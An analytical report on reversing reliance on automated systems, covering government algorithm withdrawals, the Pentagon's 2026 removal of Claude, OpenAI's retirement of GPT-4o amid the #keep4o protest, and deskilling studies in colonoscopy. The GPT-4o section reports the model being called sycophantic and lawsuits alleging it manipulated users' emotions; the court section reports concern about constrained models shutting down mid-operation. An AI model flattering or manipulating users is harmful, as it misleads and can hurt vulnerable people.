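| Doubts within government about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
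| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |

In nine of the 19 cases in the legal action row, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing, so not all 19 were lawsuits. Other factors, such as procurement disputes, were less common.

Of these cases, 31 resemble Robodebt in that an authority put the system into use and then stopped using it. Governments banned 18 of the other systems pre-emptively, abandoned three during development and dropped nine after a pilot. A government review or a legal challenge led to the cancellation of 18 of the 31, and 17 involved critical media coverage. Robodebt was thus fairly typical in needing pressure from outside the department that ran it.

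Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud had much in common with Robodebt. The state used it for automated fraud assessments from 2013 to 2015, wrongly accused thousands of people, and left them to prove their innocence. As in Australia, the system survived repeated criticism before legal challenges succeeded. The German state of Baden-Württemberg avoided this sequence with PRECOBS, a system that predicts where crimes will happen. The state invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS during a trial and used their findings in deciding not to continue.

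These cases show that governments can take decisions back from automated systems, but not how often they fail to. The list excludes systems that critics tried and failed to stop, as well as those that nobody dared to challenge. Thirty-one withdrawals out of 100 systems would suggest that withdrawal is fairly easy, while 31 out of 10,000 would suggest that it is rare. Redden and colleagues could not supply the total because most governments do not publish a register of the systems they use.

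The search method probably also exaggerates the media's importance among the reasons for ending a system, because systems that ended in a public scandal are easier to find in news reports than ones that an office quietly let lapse. The list counts pauses as well as cancellations, and a pause may not last. Robodebt itself would have qualified as a paused system in January 2017, nearly three years before the government gave up averaging.

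Redden and colleagues recommend that every level of government publish a register of its automated systems and keep it up to date. If the registers included each system's start and end dates, researchers could estimate the yearly risk of cancellation, as Berry, Burden and Howell did for American spending programmes.

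## The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the United States Department of Defense (the Pentagon) removed Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, from its classified networks. The Pentagon needed other suppliers to take over the work, whereas Australia's government could give up income averaging without finding one. Pentagon staff and contractors had built software and working habits around Claude, and they took about seven months to move to other companies' models.

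Anthropic had reached those networks by working with Amazon's cloud business and with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) to run there. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Staff used Claude to search large datasets and write software, and adoption was strong. The department ordered Claude's removal less than eight months after the contract was announced.

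### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions in its contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, quotes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

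The department argued that the military must be able to use its software for every lawful purpose, and that a supplier's restrictions could make an operation fail. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human intervention, and would not accept a general reference to lawful use instead.

Neither side could change the terms alone. Without Anthropic's agreement, the department could only stop using Claude, just as a financial regulator that distrusts credit ratings can only stop using them. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

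PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) reported that the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order came about an hour before Hegseth's deadline and allowed six months for the phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by 2 September.

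The designation affected the department's contractors as well as its own purchases, whereas cancelling a contract would have affected only the purchases. In a post, Hegseth told the contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within days, Capital Brief reported that defence technology firms were replacing Claude and that Lockheed Martin, one of the largest contractors, was expected to do the same. An investor in such firms said most of them interpreted the requirements very strictly because they held large defence contracts.

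The contractors' response shows how little political protection Anthropic had. Many of these firms had used Claude, but they depended much more on the Pentagon's money than on any one model. American health insurers could frighten Congress by threatening to close pensioners' plans, while Anthropic had no similar leverage over voters. Members of the public can also become attached to a model, but they could still use Claude at home.

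### What made Claude costly to remove

In March, Reuters spoke to Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors who were reluctant to give Claude up. Its report, carried by Air Force Times, describes several kinds of switching costs.

Some of the work of removing Claude was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven used prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One person familiar with the matter said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

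Replacing a model can require this much work because each step in a workflow depends on the format of the previous step's output. For example, a workflow might use a model to pull every ship's name and position from a day's reports, then sort the ships by port and draft a summary. If a new model writes positions in a different format, the sorting step may drop half the ships without anyone noticing. Someone therefore has to retest the whole workflow, even if the new model is as good as the old one.

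Developers had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The developers expected to lose these agents when they moved to another company's model. Like the clerk in the first section, they would lose the future value of what they had invested.

Any replacement then needed certification before the military could run it on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security and had helped the military adopt chatbots, said certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. He also expected a loss of productivity. One official said staff who had asked Claude to query large datasets were in some cases doing the job by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

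Users had also learned to work with Claude. An IT contractor said that career technical staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor considered Claude the best model and complained that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. A senior official acknowledged that developers were frustrated at losing Claude Code but thought they should not rely on a single tool.

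Some people delayed because they expected a settlement. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement while still using Claude to create workflows, so the amount of work to replace kept growing after the removal order. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to phase Claude out slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the six months were up. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to a rival or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

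These delays are an example of the adaptive expectations in Arthur's list. An office that expects Claude to return will spend little on learning another model, so its staff will get poor results from that model, which will make Claude's return look more attractive. The expectation had some basis, since as late as September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described Anthropic as "back on the right side". *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official Emil Michael replied a day later that the company was still a designated risk.

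Most of the people Reuters quoted were anonymous, and many of them liked Claude, which gave them a reason to stress the difficulties. They were also making predictions about work that had barely begun. But their accounts agree on where the difficulty lay, and the department's own timetable supports them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported on 17 March that, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products the military was using in Iran.

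For several weeks during the Iran conflict, the military relied on Claude, a product that its own leaders had called a risk to national security. An expert told Reuters that this use was "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued Claude, but the department may only have lacked time to install anything else before the fighting began.

### How the department finished in seven months

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August it announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for unclassified work (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

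On 10 September Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the transition was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

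Michael had publicly defended the blacklist, so he had a reason to make the move sound easy. His figure of 90 per cent could refer to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10 per cent may have contained the hardest cases. His praise for Grok contradicts the contractor's complaint about it in March, though they may both have been right, since companies update their models every few months.

The department missed its deadline by about a month. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had completely stopped using Claude, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*. The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because several systems contained Claude, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, which also cites the BBC. This fits the warnings Reuters had heard in March. If Michael was right about Maven, other systems must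 have held up the removal.

Even so, the department took little more than half the time in Saunders's lower estimate for certifying a single new system. That estimate may have been too high for replacing a model inside software the military had already approved. The department may also have shortened its checks, in which case some errors that longer testing would have caught will appear later.

Several circumstances made removing Claude easier than removing credit ratings from American financial rules. Financial regulators had no ready substitute for ratings, whereas the Pentagon could buy a replacement for Claude from at least three companies. Palantir had a strong reason to rebuild Maven quickly, because its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies were potentially worth more than $1 billion. The Pentagon could also order its staff to make the change. One official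 said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", although they thought the change wasteful.

Claude had also been on classified networks for at most about two years. Pierson doubted that governments would often be willing to force a change when the burden was heavy. Hegseth was willing, and the department finished roughly on the schedule it had set. But the speed of the removal does not measure its burden, which included rebuilt software, lost agents and hours spent in Excel.

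In September, an official who paid for Claude privately told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with it at home as in four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to the limits of GenAI.mil, which could not connect to other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. Claude would also have been much less useful under those limits.

### The court rulings

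The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to fight two cases. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation and called the Pentagon's actions retaliatory. The other designation relied on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

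The majority rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had punished it for its views on AI safety. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

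In October the company asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Seventeen former officials from both parties' administrations, including former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They argued that the security label was a pretext, because the department had announced the penalty on social media before it produced a formal justification, and that the ruling would threaten every defence contractor. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

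In most of the older cases, such as Medicare Advantage, dependence was a reason to leave an arrangement alone. Katsas's concern makes dependence a reason to revoke one, because the more operations rely on a model, the more damage its supplier can do by restricting it. In the terms of the county example, dependence raised the switching cost, but the department believed it also raised the gain from switching. The same reasoning could justify removing any supplier that keeps some control over how the military uses its product. It would apply less strongly to a supplier that accepts "any lawful use", although that supplier's model could still fail for technical reasons.

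The lawsuits did not slow the removal much. Unlike the lower courts in the DACA litigation, the D.C. Circuit did not suspend the government's decision while it considered the case. By the time the court ruled, the department had moved most of the work off Claude.

If Anthropic eventually wins, the department could use Claude again but would not have to. By then, its staff will have built workflows and agents on other models, and Claude would need new certification. Anyone trying to bring it back would face many of the same obstacles that Reuters described in March, which would now protect Anthropic's competitors. Airlines similarly wanted to keep deregulation once they had rebuilt their networks around it.

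### Dependence on one supplier and dependence on AI

The Pentagon revoked its delegation to Anthropic and gave the work to other AI models. The removal therefore measures how much the department depended on one vendor, but it is only weak evidence of how hard it would be to return the work to people.

The parents in the first section could replace the grandmother with a childminder. They would have to find one, introduce her to the children and explain the school's rules, which might take a month. But the mother could keep the job that ends at six. If the parents wanted to collect the children themselves, she would have to give up that job or the family would have to buy another car. Switching smoothly to a childminder would not make it easier to give up the job or buy the car.

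Switching to another AI model can cost far less than going back to manual work. In an example with invented figures, an intelligence unit uses an AI model to summarise 10,000 reports a day and employs 20 analysts to check the results. Moving to another model costs a one-off $6 million for rebuilding and testing. An analyst working without AI can summarise 100 reports a day, so the unit would need 100 analysts to do everything by hand. Training 80 more analysts at $50,000 each and paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost $52 million over four years.

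Summaries are so easy to produce with AI that commanders come to expect 30,000 a day. The same 20 analysts now check only a sample. The unit would need 280 more analysts to produce all 30,000 by hand.

| Reports a day | Moving to another model | Returning the work to people for four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $6 million | $52 million |
| 30,000 | $6 million | $182 million |

The figures leave out the fees for running the model, which the unit would save by returning to human work. The unit could change models every year at the same modest cost and never discover that the cost of doing without AI had more than tripled. If it could not hire that many analysts, it would have to produce fewer summaries, and the commanders who had come to plan around them would object. These commanders are the dependent constituency, and they have no reason to care which company's model writes the summaries.

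The Pentagon's use of AI continued to spread while it removed Claude. In September an official told Vincent that staff had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office, partly to force them to learn. On 7 October, two days after the BBC's report, the department's plans for a pilot programme became public. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the programme will use AI to manage how the department classifies and declassifies sensitive information, and that a memo blamed the existing procedures for "dysfunction".

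Dependence on Palantir may have grown as well. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the department's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. When Palantir changed the model inside Maven, users could keep the platform they knew. Replacing Maven would mean moving them to a new platform, and the older systems may no longer be available. The quick removal of Claude is therefore a poor guide to how hard it would be to remove Palantir, even though Anthropic and Palantir are both private suppliers.

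Michael concluded that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. He wants it to use several models from different companies because the industry leader changes so often. This should make it easier to drop any one supplier, if developers write workflows that run on more than one model and test them regularly. If nobody has tested a second model on the real work, developers would still have to do most of the rebuilding that Palantir faced.

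Having several suppliers could also deepen the department's dependence on AI as a whole. If one model fails or its maker withdraws it, another can take over, so managers have less reason to pay for people who can do the work unaided, and those skills may disappear sooner. The department would then find it harder than it does today to cope with a fault that affected all the models at once, or with a decision to keep AI out of some task.

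The staff who went back to Excel in March are the only direct evidence from this case about returning work to people. They could still do at least some of the work, but this was less than a year after the defence contract, and many of them must have remembered how they had worked before. Reuters did not report how much slower they were or how many tasks they gave up. The department could measure such effects by having a few units work without any AI for two weeks each year and recording how much they finish, how many mistakes they make and how many extra people they need. If the results got worse from year to year, that would show that dependence on AI was growing, even if the department could still change suppliers easily.

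## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Pentagon staff who wanted to keep Claude could complain or work slowly but had to follow orders, whereas members of the public can campaign openly when they lose an AI model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

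A company made this decision, not a state. The supplier withdrew GPT-4o from people who had handed tasks to it and wanted to keep using it, so this was not a revocation in the usual sense. The case still shows how quickly the users of an AI system can become an organised constituency, and how little power such a constituency may have.

### Removal, return and retirement

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many people had therefore got used to it without choosing it. OpenAI seems not to have expected them to miss it, since its staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch broadcast. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that AI companies had judged new models mainly by their test scores and thought less about the work and companionship that a new model might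 disrupt.

The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement (Willison, 2025).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It said it had since made newer models warmer and easier to customise. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it said, and retiring the model would let the company concentrate on those most people used.

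According to a help page from OpenAI (2026), business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. Developers could still pay to connect their software to some older versions of the model, but four days after individual subscribers lost access, OpenAI withdrew the version that had matched the one in ChatGPT.

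Campaigners objected to the figure of 0.1 per cent, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small share, but 0.1 per cent of the 800 million weekly users Altman reported in October 2025 would be 800,000 people.

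### A campaign with shrinking demands

The protesters gathered under the hashtag #keep4o. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accuses OpenAI of breaking its promises about the model, including the one about notice. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) quotes users who mourned GPT-4o after it disappeared and describes posts about AI friends whom OpenAI had "erased".

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still running eight months after the model was withdrawn. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, traces how the campaign's demands changed. Several of them concern the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it without the company's help.

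| Date | What campaigners wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The return of GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users |
| September 2025 | An end to switching emotional conversations to other models | Called the switching a safety measure and continued it |
| January 2026 | Cancellation of the retirement | Retired the model on schedule |
| February 2026 | Release of the weights for non-commercial research | Did not release them |
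| July 2026 | Release of the weights, or at least a promise not to delete them | Had not replied by October |

The main petition, started in April 2025 before the first removal, had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. It passed 20,000 only after OpenAI announced the retirement. The February petition for the weights had 472. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. The campaigners faced another loss on 23 October, when OpenAI was due to withdraw the earliest version of GPT-4o from developers.

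Keeping a model's weights costs far less than running the model for the public, and it lets the company bring the model back later. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists. By the summer of 2026, GPT-4o's supporters were asking OpenAI to do little more than preserve that model's weights.

### Work, companionship and lost choice

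The first detailed study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), covers 1,482 English posts on X (formerly Twitter) that used the hashtag in the first nine days. Two researchers read every post. They found that 402 posts (27 per cent) expressed relational attachment, such as describing GPT-4o as a friend or a source of comfort, and 192 (13 per cent) expressed dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Both appeared in 93 posts, so about a third of the posts expressed at least one.

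The practical losses resemble those of the Pentagon's developers. People had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to phrase requests and built routines around its answers. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and its sudden removal "a huge blow".

Emotional attachment is a different source of reliance. Pierson's account of lock-in is mostly about money, skills and places to live, which people can often replace at some expense. In the family from the first section, a childminder could collect the children as reliably as their grandmother, but the children would still miss her. Some users felt the same way about GPT-4o. One had given the name Rui to the character they talked with, and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A better model from OpenAI or a competitor would not make up for this loss, so such a user depends on one particular model, not just on one vendor.

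Lai also examined anger at the loss of choice. Of the posts that mentioned it, 28 per cent also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of the other posts. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was about half. That sample is very small, and complaining of having no choice is already close to claiming a right to one. But the pattern suggests that OpenAI made the protest worse by removing the old model from the menu on the day it introduced the new one.

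Wu's much larger study, from August 2026, covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, with each assigned at most one main theme. Collective action, such as sharing petitions and organising events, was the main theme of 6,262 posts, or 11 per cent. Complaints about OpenAI's conduct made up 15 per cent, as did experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2 per cent were mainly about finding an alternative.

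About 40 per cent of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The most common reason, given in 37 per cent of these posts, was trust or an emotional bond. Users' rights came up in 29 per cent and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28 per cent. When people made specific demands, they asked OpenAI to explain and answer for its decisions slightly more often than they asked for the model itself. Hardly any asked for compensation.

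Wu's exact percentages may be unreliable. One person and five AI models rechecked the reasons in 200 posts and agreed moderately well, but nobody has yet tested the sorting by theme, which produced the 11 per cent for collective action. The broader finding that users had organised is more secure, because the petitions, the vigil and the joint statement in July show it independently.

### Whether GPT-4o was really warmer

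Many protesters thought the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by giving three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with each model and scored the resulting 2,100 replies out of 10.

GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini, a small model from the next generation, averaged 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer model was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but more likely to give advice best left to a professional. When a child in one script began to reveal self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the danger, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

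These results do not prove that the protesters imagined the difference. Keeman and Keeman scored the replies with their own company's automated tool, and GPT-5-mini is not the model that OpenAI offered subscribers in place of GPT-4o. A ten-message script also cannot reproduce a relationship that developed over a year. If people were attached to GPT-4o's manner and their shared history with it, a successor could feel unfamiliar even if it scored just as well for empathy.

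### Attachment and the acceptance of regulation

If attachment makes people resist changes to a model, it might also make them resist a regulator who wants to make it safer, as *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) argues. The study covers 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English, mostly from X. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78 per cent of the Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company.

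Naito concludes that regulators and companies have limited time to change a model's behaviour before users' attachment makes this too difficult. That time may vary by country. To soften the reaction, Naito recommends gradual changes and a short period in which people can use both the old and new models.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the posts were reactions to a company's product launch. Nobody asked their writers whether they would accept a safety rule, or whether they would feel differently if a government imposed it for a stated reason. Later events also count against the strongest version of the argument, because attachment made two of OpenAI's later decisions more unpopular but did not prevent them. The company began switching emotional conversations away from GPT-4o about seven weeks after the first protest, and retired the model less than five months after that.

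None of these studies can show how common attachment was. People who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 had little reason to write #keep4o, so the percentages describe the protesters rather than ChatGPT's users as a whole. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each, so very active members may have shaped the results. People also write public posts to persuade others, and may exaggerate their grief or their loss of income. But people who stay silent may still care, as the late rise in support for the Affordable Care Act showed.

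Surveying randomly chosen GPT-4o users before the retirement and again some months later would give better evidence. The survey could show how many felt attached, how many cancelled their subscriptions and how many had stopped missing the model. OpenAI could add its own records of who left.

### Why the campaign won six months and then lost

The protesters were in a strong position in August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model until the day OpenAI removed it, so the change affected a large part of ChatGPT's users at once. Restoring it was also fairly easy, because OpenAI was still running the model for developers. The company restored it only for paying users, who could reduce its revenue by cancelling.

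By February most of this had changed. GPT-5 and its successors had been the default for six months, so new users had no reason to get attached to GPT-4o, and existing ones gradually moved on. Suppose 1,000 people still choose an old model, 5 per cent of those remaining switch each week, and nobody joins. After six months only about 260 are left. They will tend to be the most devoted, so a protest can intensify even as the number of users falls. Wu's count of posts was highest around the February retirement, when the campaign lost. Medicare Advantage plans, by contrast, kept enrolling new members who would defend the programme.

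The financial threat was modest too. If 800,000 people had each been paying $20 a month and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $192 million a year. That was about 1 per cent of its revenue, then running at more than $20 billion a year. Many would have stayed for the newer models. The petition's signatures amount to only 3 per cent of 800,000, and some signatories may never have paid.

Keeping GPT-4o also had costs. OpenAI did not publish them, but it would have had to reserve computing power for the model and maintain it. The model's agreeable manner was a legal risk too. OpenAI had withdrawn one update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that critics called a version of the model borderline sycophantic. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions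 in long conversations. This is a clear case of self-undermining feedback, because the agreeableness that made some people defend the model also led others to sue OpenAI. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced the retirement, so their influence on the decision is uncertain.

The users had no vote on OpenAI's decisions and no obvious legal claim. An American agency that ended a programme would have had to consider how people had relied on it, but that duty does not apply to private companies. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" might have given subscribers a stronger case if he had said how much. They could still have asked politicians for help, but a few hundred thousand people spread over many countries are unlikely to decide an election.

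The six months were a real concession because they gave people time to adapt their work and say goodbye. They also suited OpenAI, which used the time to improve the replacement and let demand for the old model fall. Naito had recommended an overlap of this kind to make such changes easier to accept.

Users of other models later got more warning. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two older models, with 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. The protest may have contributed to this, though OpenAI did not mention it in the announcement.

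### The protest over ChatGPT's voices

A dispute over ChatGPT's voice modes has followed a similar course. OpenAI planned to remove Standard voice in September 2025 but gave up the plan after users complained, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard*. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire Standard and another older mode, Advanced, on 11 December.

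OpenAI again had a new product that most people had adopted. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that the company says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT now uses GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the protesters as a small but vocal group. SEXTECHGUIDE's *ChatGPT users petition OpenAI to spare 'Standard' voice for a second time* (2026) reports that their petitions have thousands of signatures in total. One supporter wrote that a Standard voice sounds like his late brother. By 7 December, OpenAI had not told the site whether it would reconsider.

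These campaigners have tried a different argument. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), a petition by the founder of an online group with more than 1,100 members, asks supporters not to describe ChatGPT as a romantic partner or their only companion. It warns that such messages would turn the discussion towards OpenAI's concerns about emotional reliance. It asks them instead to say how they use the voices at work, whether they need them because of a disability, and whether they would cancel a subscription or advise an employer against buying one.

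This advice makes sense for people who want to influence a company, but it will make their posts harder to interpret. A researcher who repeated Lai's study on this protest might find more dependence for work and less attachment, even if people wanted the old voices for the same reasons as before.

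## Whether delegation to AI creates dependence faster or more strongly

GPT-4o's users organised within hours of losing the model, yet OpenAI retired it six months later. Dependence on AI can therefore form quickly and still be too weak to prevent a withdrawal. The evidence is better on speed than on strength, because nobody has used modern AI long enough to show how hard it would be to give up after twenty years.

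### How quickly people and governments have taken up AI

Adoption figures show how many people could become dependent on AI, but they are a poor guide to how many already are. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and about 800 million people were using it every week by October 2025, while Medicare Advantage took four decades to enrol half of the people eligible for it. But anyone can open a free chatbot account in a minute and drop it as easily, and someone who uses a chatbot to find recipes would lose little if it disappeared.

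Governments have moved more slowly than the public, but their use of AI is growing fast too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. In Britain, 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 had deployed AI. These figures are two to three years old, and in them a tool that drafts emails counts the same as one that decides claims.

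Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that few citizens had dealt directly with an AI-enabled government service by May 2025. Such services could be used much more widely. They cite an estimate that the British government handles about a billion small transactions a year, such as passport renewals, and many of these follow fixed rules that suit automation.

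Much of the growth in reliance on AI happens without a formal decision. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, cites early evidence that staff in public organisations often start using generative AI before their organisation issues guidance. An office that reviews its contracts every three years will miss dependence on tools that staff began using without a contract.

Dependence itself can also form within a couple of years, as the Pentagon's difficulties in replacing Claude showed. Doctors may adapt even faster.

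### Loss of skill

A colonoscopy lets a doctor find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Four Polish clinics introduced such software at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off automatically according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement to see how well 19 doctors worked without the software. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

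In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the software. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The study has no comparison group of clinics that never used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, a change in the kinds of patient or an existing trend could also explain the fall. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths.

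Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software marking growths for them. That would still harm patients, but a doctor could probably correct a bad habit faster than relearn a lost skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish study's.

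| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Afterwards, their rate was about the same as before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage, so the group's result is uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a final rate anywhere between about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, and about 31 per cent, which would be a rise.

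The two studies may both be right. The software did not help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. If so, skill loss would depend on how much people rely on a system, and the most useful systems would cause the greatest loss.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

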